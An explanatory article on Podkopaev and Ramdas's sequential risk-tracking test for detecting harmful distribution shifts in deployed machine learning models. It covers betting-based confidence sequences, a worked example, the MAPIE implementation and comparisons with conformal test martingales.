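# Podkopaev and Ramdas on tracking a deployed model's risk and detecting harmful distribution shifts

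## Why a monitor should ignore shifts that do no harm

A machine learning model learns a prediction rule from examples. For instance, it can learn to diagnose new scans from past scans and their diagnoses. Before release, its developers test the rule on examples held back from training and use the error rate to predict how often it will err in use. That prediction is good only while the data in use resemble the test data. Often they stop resembling them, as when hospitals replace their scanners or different patients come in. The model still returns diagnoses as before, and somebody has to decide whether to leave it alone, evaluate it again or retrain it.

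In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022), Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a statistical test that runs alongside a deployed model. They posted the paper in October 2021 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held online in April 2022. Their stated aim is that a machine learning system should alert its users to possibly unsafe behaviour instead of failing silently. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) had already raised the problem of silent failure in *Failing Loudly*. They contrasted learned models with ordinary software, where a compiler can catch an input of the wrong type before the program runs. A classifier has no such check and will return a label for almost any input.

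### Loss, risk and kinds of shift

A *loss* is a number that scores how bad one prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A hospital that considers missed tumours worse than needless biopsies could choose a loss that gives missed tumours a higher score. The test needs a loss with a known minimum and maximum. In the paper, *risk* is a model's expected loss on data from a given distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate, so a model that mislabels 3 scans in 100 has a risk of 0.03.

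The *source* is the distribution on which developers evaluated the model before release, and the *target* is the distribution of the data it receives afterwards. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input stays the same. For example, a clinic may begin to see older patients, while a scan with a given appearance indicates disease as often as before. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when an epidemic gives more patients influenza with the usual symptoms. If p is the source distribution, q the target, x an input and y its label, covariate shift means q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x) and label shift means q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y).

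Neither definition involves the model, so neither determines whether a shift is a cause for concern. To decide that, the user must set a *tolerance*, ε_tol, which is the rise in risk they will accept without an alarm. A shift is *harmful* if it raises the risk above the source risk by more than ε_tol, and *benign* otherwise. With a source risk of 0.03 and a tolerance of 0.05, a shift is benign if the risk stays at or below 0.08, which includes shifts that lower the risk. Whether a shift counts as harmful therefore depends partly on the user's judgement of how serious the model's errors are, which the data cannot supply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) still set the alarm threshold at the source risk plus the tolerance in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

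### A large shift that does little damage

Podkopaev and Ramdas open with an example of a benign label shift. Points in the plane belong to one of two classes. Each class is a round Gaussian with unit variance, centred on the horizontal axis at −2 for class 0 and +2 for class 1. Class 1 makes up 70% of the points in the source distribution and 30% in the target.

The rule with the lowest possible error on the source predicts class 1 whenever the horizontal coordinate exceeds ln(0.3/0.7)/4, or about −0.21. The cut-off sits slightly left of centre because class 1 is the commoner class there. A class 1 point lands on the wrong side of it with probability 0.0135, a class 0 point with probability 0.0369. Weighting these by the class shares gives

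- source risk: 0.7 × 0.0135 + 0.3 × 0.0369 ≈ 0.021
- target risk: 0.3 × 0.0135 + 0.7 × 0.0369 ≈ 0.030

Although the class proportions have reversed, the model makes only about one extra mistake per hundred predictions. Perfect retraining would prevent only that one mistake, since by symmetry the best rule for the target also errs 2.1% of the time. Even the most extreme mix, with no class 1 at all, would raise the error only to 3.7%.

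The shift is nonetheless obvious in the data. About 35 of 50 source points belong to class 1, compared with about 15 of 50 target points, and chance typically moves either count by only about 3. A test for any difference between the distributions would raise an alarm almost at once. The alarm would be correct, since the distributions do differ, but an engineer who investigated it would find almost nothing to fix.

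If the centres are instead at −1 and +1, the clouds overlap heavily, and the same change in class shares raises the error of the source-optimal rule from about 13.9% to 22.1%, which is harmful at a tolerance of five points. The error rises more than in the first case because the model errs more often on the class that has become common.

A lemma in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on monitoring pretrained models for tabular data, shows that the accuracy gap depends only on how much probability moves onto the region where the model is mistaken, which no statistic computed without labels can measure. The problem also occurs beyond toy Gaussians. The paper's own label-free shift statistic raised false alarms on benign shifts in data on bank marketing, diabetes readmissions, credit default and celebrity photographs. Averaged over the benign cases, it raised false alarms half the time.

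### Two requirements, and what earlier tests met

Podkopaev and Ramdas require a warning system to detect harmful shifts while ignoring benign ones, and to let the user check performance continuously without raising the rate of false alarms. Each requirement had some precedent by 2021, but the methods closest to theirs tended to meet only one.

Rabanser and colleagues took the standard approach of comparing a batch of source inputs with a batch of target inputs and testing whether the two came from the same distribution. They knew that many shifts are harmless, and they offered a heuristic for telling "malignant" shifts from benign ones. It involves training a classifier to separate source from target inputs, obtaining true labels for the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target, and checking how well the deployed model does on them. This is a sensible way to diagnose a shift after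 an alarm, but it has no error guarantee, and it examines the most unusual inputs, on which a model may do badly even if its average loss has hardly changed.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed retraining a model when enough evidence has built up against the assumption that the observations are independent and identically distributed. Their measure of evidence, a *conformal test martingale*, works like the capital of a gambler who bets that the order of the data carries information. The game is fair if the order carries none. In a fair game, capital that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The method's strength is that a user can therefore check the capital continuously, for any length of time, and raise the alarm if it reaches 100.

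A benign shift breaks the assumption of identically distributed data just as a harmful one does, so an alarm about it counts as correct. Vovk and colleagues partly recognized this problem. They noted that if the bets depend on the model's prediction errors and the model copes well with a moderate covariate shift, the martingale will not react, which is appropriate because no retraining is needed. But they also tried a version that ignores labels and scores each input by its distance from the nearest training example. On a wine data set that switched from white to red, this version was the fastest, with a median delay of 29 observations against 55 for the best version based on prediction errors. The switch did hurt the models' performance, but because this version used only the inputs, it would have raised the same alarm even if the models had rated the red wines well. Even the versions based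 on errors have no natural way to include a tolerance, and Podkopaev and Ramdas object, with supporting simulations, that such martingales detect departures from identically distributed data rather than a decline in performance from a benchmark.

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022), which first appeared in July 2021, has a similar aim to Podkopaev and Ramdas's work. The null hypothesis of its test, D-SOS, is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample, whereas the null hypothesis of older tests was that the two were equal. D-SOS gives each observation an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is, and then compares how much of each sample lies beyond a threshold, over many thresholds with different weights. A new sample that is different but no more outlying should not raise an alarm. Users choose the score and can use a proxy for predictive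 performance, so "worse" can come close to "worse predicted". How close depends on the score, since an unusual input may be easy to classify and an ordinary one hard. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, D-SOS makes a single comparison between two samples of fixed size, whereas a deployed model produces new data every day.

### Why an ordinary test fails when it is run again and again

Running a one-time test every morning breaks its guarantee on the false alarm rate. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every run.

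Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago in clinical trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recalls McPherson's illustration that testing the data ten times as they accumulate, without adjustment, raises a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% would have required a threshold of 1.07% for each test. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) observed in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that companies running experiments on their websites still often watched the results continuously with methods that assume a fixed sample size.

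Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the failure using draws that equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. They computed two lower confidence bounds for the mean, each with a permitted error probability of δ = 0.1. One, based on the central limit theorem, is the sample mean minus 1.28 standard errors. The other is a betting-based bound designed for continuous use. An error occurs when a bound lies above the true mean of 0.6. In monitoring, where the draws would be losses, such an error can produce an alarm about a rise in risk that never happened.

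Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested a central-limit bound and a betting-based bound at 100 fixed sample sizes between 20 and 1,000, drawing 100 fresh samples at each size and checking the bounds once per sample. Both bounds stayed within the permitted failure rate of 10%. They then generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 draws, recomputed the bounds as the data came in, and counted a sequence as failed from the first moment its bound overshot the true mean. The failure rate of the central-limit bound soon passed 10%, while that of the betting-based bound stayed below it. More data would not have fixed the central-limit bound. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running mean eventually strays from the true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors, so a user who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm.

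The obvious remedy is to make the test stricter at each look. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the error budget δ among the looks so that the parts total no more than δ. If the number of looks is unlimited, the parts must shrink. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules, one that assigns δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, and one that shrinks more slowly, assigning 6δ/(π²i²) to look number i. Both are valid, but they considerably reduce *power*, the chance of detecting a real change.

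Correcting the bound for repeated looks makes it much looser. Suppose the user looks after every 25 draws, as in the paper's first comparison. At the fortieth look, after 1,000 draws, the uncorrected bound lies about 0.02 below the sample mean. Under the slower schedule the gap is about 0.06, so a true excess of 0.05 would usually still go undetected. Under the halving schedule the gap is about 0.11, and it stays there however long the user waits, because the multiplier on the standard error grows as fast as the standard error shrinks. In the paper's simulation, the halving schedule's bounds likewise did not tighten with more data, and the betting-based bound was tighter than both corrected bounds at every sample size. It remained tighter when the slower schedule was used with a look after every draw.

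Bonferroni is so wasteful because it adds up the chances of error at each look as if two errors never coincided. But the thirty-ninth and fortieth looks share 975 draws, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

A *sequential test* avoids the waste by treating the whole stream as one experiment. The user can re-run it whenever data arrive and stop at any time, and its false alarm level δ limits the probability of *ever* raising an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred. A *confidence sequence* makes this possible. Howard and colleagues define it as a sequence of confidence sets, one for each sample size, that all contain the quantity of interest at once with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds only for one sample size chosen beforehand. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance of ever missing the quantity is at most 5%, even if the user decides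 when to check by looking at the data.

The betting-based bound in the simulation is one edge of such a sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up a separate game for each candidate value of the mean, with payoffs that are fair only if that value is correct. A statistician starts each game with one unit of money, bets on each observation before it arrives, and rejects the candidate value once the money reaches 1/α. The probability of ever rejecting the true mean is at most α over the entire run, by the same argument as for the gambler of Vovk and colleagues, so the bound needs no correction for the number of looks.

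A confidence sequence has to be wider than a confidence interval for a single moment, because it must hold at every moment. One construction by Howard and colleagues stayed within twice the width of the ordinary central-limit interval while the sample size grew by five orders of magnitude.

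## How to set up and run the test

Before the model goes live, its user chooses a loss, a tolerance and a false alarm level. The rest of the test is computed from labelled data. The model can be a black box, because the test uses only its losses.

### Choosing the loss and the tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas require a bounded loss because otherwise a few very rare predictions with enormous losses could dominate the risk, and no finite sample could rule them out. Logarithmic loss does not qualify because it is infinite when a model gives zero probability to the true label. Squared error in regression qualifies only if the outcomes are bounded, which is a reasonable assumption for rainfall but perhaps not for financial losses.

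Their paper covers several bounded losses:

- *Misclassification* is the 0-or-1 loss described above.
- *Cost-weighted error* charges each mistake a cost that depends on the true label.
- The *Brier score* applies to models that output probabilities. It is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. A model that gives a disease a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the patient has it and 0.64 if not.
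- *Miscoverage* applies to models that output a set of candidate labels. It is 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise.

The choice of loss function affects which changes the monitor can detect and how fast. The Brier score can rise while accuracy stays the same, for example if predicted probabilities no longer match actual frequencies. It can also rise because the labels have become harder for any model to predict, which retraining would not fix. Weighting errors by severity widens the bounds. If a missed tumour has a loss of 10 and a needless biopsy a loss of 1, losses range from 0 to 10, and a bound that depends only on the range is ten times as wide as for misclassification loss.

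The user can set the risk limit in three ways. An absolute tolerance puts the limit at R_S + ε_tol, where R_S is the source risk. A relative tolerance puts it at (1 + ε_tol)R_S, which suits losses such as the Brier score, because few users have an intuition for what a rise of 0.05 means. With a source risk of 0.03, a tolerance of 0.10 allows a risk of 0.13 if it is absolute but only 0.033 if it is relative. The user can also ignore the source risk and set a fixed limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

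### The hypotheses and the alarm rule

If the target distribution is constant, with risk R_T, the test decides between

- H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol (no shift, or a benign one)
- H₁: R_T > R_S + ε_tol (a harmful shift)

Target data often drift, however, and then there is no single R_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas replace it with the *running risk*, the average of the expected losses at all target points so far:

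R_T^(t) = (1/t) × (E[loss at point 1] + … + E[loss at point t])

The null hypothesis becomes that the running risk R_T^(t) is at most R_S + ε_tol at every t, and the alternative is that it exceeds this limit at some t. In this version, the target points must be independent, but each can come from a different distribution.

The user knows neither risk and has to estimate both, so the false alarm level δ must cover two possible errors. The user splits it into δ_S for the source and δ_T for the target, usually in equal halves. The procedure then runs as follows:

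1. From labelled source data that played no part in training, compute an upper confidence bound U_S on the source risk. It may fall below R_S with probability at most δ_S.
2. As target labels arrive, update a lower confidence bound L_t on the target risk. The probability that it *ever* exceeds the target risk must be at most δ_T.
3. Raise the alarm the first time that L_t > U_S + ε_tol. For a relative tolerance, the condition is L_t > (1 + ε_tol)U_S.

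The source sample has a fixed size, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough for step 1. Step 2 needs a confidence sequence because the user checks L_t repeatedly. Labels may arrive late or in batches, and the user can update L_t once per batch instead of after each label. With a fixed limit, step 1 is unnecessary and all of δ can go to the target.

### Why false alarms stay below δ

The proof is short. Suppose that neither bound fails, so that U_S is at least R_S and L_t never exceeds the running risk. If the null hypothesis is true, then at every t

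L_t ≤ R_T^(t) ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U_S + ε_tol

and the alarm condition never holds. A false alarm therefore requires that L_t was too high at some time or that U_S was too low. The first has probability at most δ_T and the second at most δ_S, so the probability of either is at most δ_T + δ_S = δ. The same chain works for a relative tolerance, with (1 + ε_tol)R_S ≤ (1 + ε_tol)U_S as its last step.

The test does not assume any particular kind of distribution shift, such as covariate shift or label shift. The probability δ is taken over the draw of both the source sample and the target stream. The user computes U_S only once, so an unlucky source sample can leave it too low for the whole test. If the model also performs just within the tolerance, an eventual false alarm may be almost certain.

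### Four ways to compute the bounds

The proof works with any valid bounds, but loose ones delay or prevent the alarm. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the classical tool for such problems, requires knowing the distribution of the losses under each hypothesis. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare four bounds that require only a known range for the losses, here 0 to 1.

All four bounds come from the betting games described above, with one game for each candidate value m of the mean loss. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each loss Z_i by a factor, which differs between the bounds. The factor is never negative and, if the true mean is m, has an expected value of at most 1, so by *Ville's inequality* the wealth has probability at most δ_T of ever reaching 1/δ_T. The lower bound L_t is the smallest m for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ_T.

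*Hoeffding's bound* uses the factor exp(λ(Z_i − m) − λ²/8), where λ > 0 is the size of the bet. Subtracting λ²/8 keeps the factor's expected value at or below 1 even for the most variable losses possible, which are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Most models are wrong less often than a coin toss, so this term is usually larger than necessary. For example, the losses of a model with a 10% error rate have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 in the worst case.

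The margin of the *empirical Bernstein bound* depends on how far each loss fell from the average of the earlier ones, so the bound is tight when the losses vary little. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give a version with an explicit formula, in which the bets λ_i shrink as data accumulate.

The *betting bound* has no such charge. The gambler's wealth is

K_t(m) = (1 + λ_1(Z_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(Z_t − m))

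where the gambler sets each λ_i, between 0 and 1/m, before seeing Z_i. If the mean is m, every factor has an expected value of exactly 1. In the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein games the expected value is usually below 1, so the gambler slowly loses money even when m is right, and needs more data to reject an m that is wrong. The betting bound has no explicit formula, but a computer can find it by trying a grid of values of m.

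All of this assumes that the losses share a common mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the betting wealth for a candidate mean m is a martingale exactly when every loss has mean m given the earlier ones. When the mean drifts, bounds with shrinking bets do not estimate the running risk, which weights all losses equally. In the Hoeffding version with Podkopaev and Ramdas's recommended bets and δ_T = 0.025, the first loss counts about fifteen times as much as the thousandth.

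The *conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound* of Howard and colleagues avoids this problem. It uses the average wealth of many gamblers, each of whom keeps a single λ for the whole game, weighted by a gamma distribution over λ. Since no gambler can expect to make money, their average wealth can't be expected to grow either. Because no gambler changes λ, every loss counts equally, so the bound holds for the running mean even if the mean drifts. Its drawback is that computing it requires solving an equation numerically at each step.

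In *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, Chugg and Ramdas (2025) derived an explicit formula for a bound that also allows drift and typically becomes usable within the first hundred observations. In a test on draws whose mean was 0.8 for roughly the first 1,000 observations and 0.2 afterwards, their bound and an older one by Howard and colleagues followed the running mean, but the explicit bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas did not.

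In their experiments on real data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use the betting bound for the source, where a common mean is a fair assumption, and the conjugate-mixture bound for the target, where the mean may drift. In their simulations without drift, the betting bound was generally tighter on the target only for small samples, so using the conjugate-mixture bound to allow for drift sacrifices little tightness.

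Betting can still be valid under drift if the null hypothesis is stricter. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) bet against a fixed limit and prove that the false alarm guarantee holds if the risk at every step, given the past, is within the limit. They do not need independent data either. The choice of hypothesis matters when a model deteriorates after a good start. Suppose a model errs on 5% of its first 1,000 points and on 30% of the next 300, so its running risk is 10.8%. If the limit is 15%, an alarm then is false under the running-risk hypothesis but correct under the stricter one.

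### An example worked by hand

The following example uses Hoeffding's bound for both the source and target risks, with a constant λ for the target, because the arithmetic is easy to check. With a constant λ, the target bound also covers the running risk. Hoeffding's bound is looser than the bounds Podkopaev and Ramdas use on real data.

A model errs on 100 of 1,000 source points. The user sets ε_tol = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, so δ_S = δ_T = 0.025, and ln(1/0.025) = 3.689. The source side gives

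- U_S = 0.100 + √(3.689 / 2,000) = 0.100 + 0.043 = 0.143
- alarm line: 0.143 + 0.050 = 0.193

For the target, taking logarithms of the gambler's wealth and solving for m gives

L_t = observed mean − (ln(1/δ_T)/(λt) + λ/8)

The user must fix λ in advance. Setting λ = √(8 × 3.689 / 500) = 0.243 makes the bound tightest at the 500th point, and the amount to subtract is then 15.18/t + 0.030. At a steady error rate of 30%, L_t is 0.118 after 100 points and passes 0.193 after about 200.

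The table shows when the test raises an alarm for several error rates, assuming the observed rate is steady from the first point. The last column shows the effect of a smaller λ.

| Steady error rate | Alarm with λ = 0.243 | Alarm with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about point 200 | about point 390 |
| 25% | about point 570 | about point 830 |
| 22% | never | about point 2,530 |
| 16% | never | never |

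If the true source risk is 10%, a shift to 16% counts as harmful because it exceeds the 15% limit. But L_t stays below the observed 16%, so it cannot reach the 19.3% alarm threshold. In a real stream the observed rate would fluctuate, but an alarm would still require L_t to exceed the true risk, which happens with probability at most 2.5%.

With λ = 0.243, a steady error rate has to exceed 22.3% to set off the alarm, which is 7.3 percentage points above the 15% at which harm begins. Of these, 4.3 points are the margin in U_S, which comes from the source sample and does not shrink with more target data. The other 3.0 points are the term λ/8, which stays the same however large t becomes.

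The second part is easier to remove. A smaller constant λ lowers the floor but delays the alarm for large shifts, as the table shows. Bets that shrink over time remove the floor, and so does the conjugate-mixture bound, which also allows drift. A tighter bound also triggers the alarm earlier. At a steady 30% error rate, the ideal constant bet against a mean of 0.193 is λ = 0.69, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.55 after each error and by 0.87 after each correct prediction. The wealth then passes 1/δ_T = 40 at about point 113 instead of 200. A gambler who does not know the error rate in advance would usually need somewhat longer.

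The user can shrink the part due to the source with more labelled source data or a bound that adapts to the variance. Such a bound would cut the margin from 0.043 to roughly 0.026 in this example, and Podkopaev and Ramdas report about 0.025 for 1,000 points in a similar simulation. Changing the split of δ helps much less. Raising δ_S from 0.025 to 0.04 lowers the Hoeffding margin only to 0.040. Lowering the alarm line to 16% would take about 18,400 source points with Hoeffding's bound, or roughly 7,000 with one that adapts to the variance.

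Small excesses over the tolerance take a long time to detect. Even if a user knew that the source risk was exactly 10% and set the alarm line at 15%, the ideal gambler would need about 9,600 labelled target points to distinguish a 16% error rate from a tolerable one. If that delay is unacceptable, a lower tolerance will shorten it, but it will also cause alarms about smaller rises in risk.

### The MAPIE library

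MAPIE, an open-source Python library for quantifying prediction uncertainty, includes the procedure as RiskMonitoring in its 2026 documentation. According to the source code in MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, the tool splits δ in half, computes U_S with Hoeffding's bound and L_t with the conjugate-mixture bound, and accepts an absolute, relative or fixed limit. δ and the tolerance both default to 0.05. The documentation describes labels and predictions as binary.

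The code uses Hoeffding's bound for the source error, which sets a higher alarm line than the betting bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, so the code will miss some shifts that their version would detect. The code also halves δ when the user supplies a fixed limit, which is unnecessary if the limit does not come from source data. In that case, a user who wants a 5% false alarm level can set the level to 10%. The alarm indicator depends only on the latest value of L_t, so it switches off if the model recovers and L_t falls back below the line, whereas the test in the paper stops at the first crossing. This cannot add false alarms, but a user who checks the indicator only occasionally could miss a real alarm.

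In the example in MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper bound on the source risk is 0.080, which puts the alarm threshold at 0.130. The example feeds the monitor three streams of 800 points in batches of 25. The monitor raises no alarm on the stable stream, and it detects the abrupt shift halfway through the second stream and the slow drift in the third. Each stream is run only once, so the example shows the workflow but gives little evidence about error rates.

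The theoretical explanation in MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests* misstates the guarantee. Its formula limits the probability that the deployed model's risk is acceptable, and its closing sentence describes false alerts as controlled at "level 1 − δ". The correct guarantee, proved above, is that the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

MAPIE's developers say the main practical limit is that the monitor needs labels for production data. They say the labels can be delayed and incomplete, and suggest labelling some production samples each month. On an overview page, they also ask for labelled batches to be representative. If staff label only the cases that look suspicious, L_t will describe the risk on those cases, and the alarm may sound even if the model is doing well overall.

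## What the experiments detected and missed

### Label shift in simulation

Podkopaev and Ramdas began with data for which they could calculate the true risk. They used the two overlapping Gaussian classes described earlier, centred at −1 and +1, but made class 1 the rarer one, with a source share of 0.25. The best rule for that source predicts class 1 only when the horizontal coordinate exceeds ln(3)/2, or about 0.55. It mislabels 6.1% of class 0 points and 32.6% of class 1 points. If π is the share of class 1 in the target, then

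target risk ≈ 0.061 + 0.265π

The source risk is about 0.127. With ε_tol = 0.05 the limit is 0.177, so the shift becomes harmful at a share of about 0.44. The model is more accurate than it was on the source when the share is below 0.25.

Podkopaev and Ramdas computed U_S from 1,000 source points and tried 20 target shares, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. For each share they drew up to 2,000 target points in batches of 50, and they repeated the process 250 times. The tests whose bounds adapt to the variance detected harmful shifts more often, and with fewer target points, than the test based on Hoeffding's bound. The test based on the betting bound detected them most often and needed the fewest points. The ranking was similar when they monitored the Brier score with a relative tolerance of 10%.

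Some of the harmful shifts were nearly impossible to detect in this design. The source margin, about 0.025 with the betting bound, put the alarm threshold near 0.202, which the target risk reaches only at a share of about 0.53. Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 (for δ_S = 0.025) would raise that share to about 0.60. The experiment also capped the target data at 2,000 points. With δ_T = 0.025, a gambler who knew the true error rate would need about 140 labels at a share of 0.9 but about 2,000 at 0.62. Four of the eleven harmful shares lie below 0.62, so even the best version of the test should often miss them.

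In a second simulation, the target drifted. The share of class 1 started at 0.25 and rose by 0.1 after every 200 points until it reached 0.85. Podkopaev and Ramdas used the conjugate-mixture bound, which allows for drift, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase, though it can't have done so early. The error rate on new points passes the limit of 0.177 at point 401, when the share rises to 0.45. Because the running risk also includes the easier points before that, it passes the limit only at about point 945. It reaches the alarm line of 0.202 at about point 1,320, when the model is already mislabelling 29% of new points.

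### Corrupted images

The experiments on real data used then-standard image benchmarks, including MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network with two convolutional layers on clean digits, then fed it either clean images or images altered by motion blur, a superimposed zigzag line or translation, which moves the digit within the frame. For each setting, they ran 50 trials of a test designed to detect a 10% rise in misclassification risk. Only translation was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest of the three changes because the digit remains legible. They trained five networks to check that the result did not depend on a single training run, and translation was harmful for all five. The creators of MNIST-C had already found that such networks tend to fail on translated digits when trained only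 on unaltered images.

This is a good argument for monitoring losses, because an engineer who looked at samples of the incoming images would probably have worried about the zigzags and not about the translated digits.

For CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted colour photographs in ten categories, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored prediction sets instead of single labels. The underlying model was a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier that was about 80.5% accurate. A wrapper added labels to each set in order of estimated probability. They tuned the wrapper on 1,000 clean images so that, with probability at least 0.95, the sets would omit the true label no more than 10% of the time. They computed U_S from another 1,000 images and used the rest as the target, either clean or with one of three levels of fog. At ε_tol = 0.05, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

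The prediction sets grew as the fog thickened, which partly explains why lighter fog reduced coverage so little. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tuned the wrapper to 5% miscoverage, the sets became larger still and fog reduced coverage less, although the heaviest fog still set off the alarm consistently. Miscoverage loss does not penalise large sets, so a model that lists half the categories in fog could stay within the tolerance while becoming much less useful. A user who cares about this would have to monitor set size too.

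A last example involves covariate shift. A logistic regression learns to separate a cluster at the origin from a second class on one arc of a surrounding circle. In the target data, the second class spreads around the whole circle, so no straight line can separate the two. The test detected the harm after a small number of target points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas created the shift in all of these experiments and had every label at once. The networks were small even for 2021, and only later work studied language models and naturally occurring shifts.

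### Conformal test martingales on the same classes

Podkopaev and Ramdas also used the simulated classes to examine the main rival approach, the conformal test martingales of Vovk and colleagues. They chose a score that depends on the model's errors, the total probability the model gives to labels it ranks above the true one. They ran the martingale 50 times on each of five streams.

In the first stream, class 1 made up 75% of the points from the start, which gives an error rate of 26%, about twice the source risk. The martingales did not grow, because a stream that is shifted throughout is still identically distributed. The second stream began with 100 points from the source. This improved detection, but only a small fraction of the runs raised an alarm. The martingale ranks each new score among all the scores so far. After an early shift, most of those scores soon come from shifted points,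 so a new shifted point no longer looks unusual.

In two streams, the share of class 1 rose slowly, by 0.05 every 75 points. One went from 0.10 to 0.45, which Podkopaev and Ramdas treat as benign, and the other from 0.50 to 0.85, which is harmful. The martingales behaved alike on both. This is unsurprising, because under the risk formula above the error rate rises by 9.3 percentage points in each stream, from 8.7% to 18.0% in the first and from 19.3% to 28.6% in the second. The two drifts differ in how their risk compares with the source risk of 12.7%, which the martingale's calculation does not use. The martingales were consistently successful only on the fifth stream, where the share jumped by 0.2 every 150 points, from 0.1 to 0.9.

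The objection about harm seems right, but the result on early shifts depends partly on the set-up. The martingales started with at most 100 source points in the early-shift streams, whereas the risk test had 1,000 in the main simulation. The paper also reports only martingale results for these five streams. On the first stream, a risk test with an alarm line of 0.202 would have needed roughly 380 labels even with ideal bets.

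Later researchers have agreed with this explanation and tried to fix the martingale. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also find that a growing reference set makes early changes especially hard to detect. The usual remedy is to compare every new score with a fixed set of source scores. But reusing the same set makes the ranks dependent, so the original proof no longer applies. Shaer and colleagues (2026) handle this by penalizing the martingale for the uncertainty in the reference set, while Kuang and Xia derive the exact distribution of each new rank given the earlier ones and bet against that distribution.

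The penalised version reacts slowly to late shifts. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that its median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations. Their method spreads the initial money over gamblers who start at different times, so some is left when the shift arrives. It was two to five times faster at detecting shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. Like the other repairs, it doesn't add a tolerance.

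### The reply in WATCH

In *WATCH* (International Conference on Machine Learning 2025, revised 2026), Prinster, Han and colleagues try to make conformal martingales ignore some harmless shifts. An ordinary conformal martingale gives all earlier scores equal weight when it ranks a new one. Theirs weights each earlier score by how much more common its input has become. They estimate this with a classifier trained to tell source inputs from recent ones. If a hospital's patients become younger, earlier scores from younger patients get more weight, so the new scores look normal as long as the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed.

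A second martingale is computed from the inputs alone. Its rise triggers the reweighting, and it also helps diagnose the cause of an alarm, which the risk test does not do. If both martingales rise, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one rises, the relation between input and label has probably changed (*concept shift*).

In one experiment on a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues moved the sample towards younger, better-educated people after 500 of 3,000 test points. The model's prediction intervals still covered the truth at least 90% of the time. Standard martingales raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted ones did not, and the reweighted intervals became narrower. But a "benign" shift here is one the method can adapt to, which is different from one that keeps the risk within a tolerance. In a synthetic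 example with a poorly chosen classifier, the weights failed to correct for the shift, and the martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had increased. A monitor of miscoverage risk would count that shift as benign.

Prinster and colleagues also report that direct risk tracking tends to detect harm more slowly than the martingale. They induced concept shifts in three tabular data sets by biasing the labels according to selected inputs. The shifts began 100 points after deployment, and the detection delay was averaged over 200 random seeds. The risk test monitored miscoverage with a tolerance of zero, and both methods had a false alarm level of 0.01.

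They ran a second comparison under a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. For this guarantee, Podkopaev and Ramdas had proposed starting a new risk test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of them rejects. The martingale counterpart, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, sums the martingale's growth since each earlier time point. Both had an expected time to a false alarm, or average run length, of 20,000 observations. The table lists the delays, in observations, for the versions with weighted prediction intervals.

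| Data set | Weighted martingale | Risk test | Shiryaev–Roberts | Restarted risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductivity | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, the martingale was more than three times as fast as the risk test on every data set. Most of the gap disappears in the last two columns, and the methods are nearly tied on bike sharing. This suggests that much of the risk test's delay comes from including its whole history, which restarting avoids. But with restarting, the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of observations. In a timing experiment, the restarted tests took between 82 and 216 seconds, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure took less than one.

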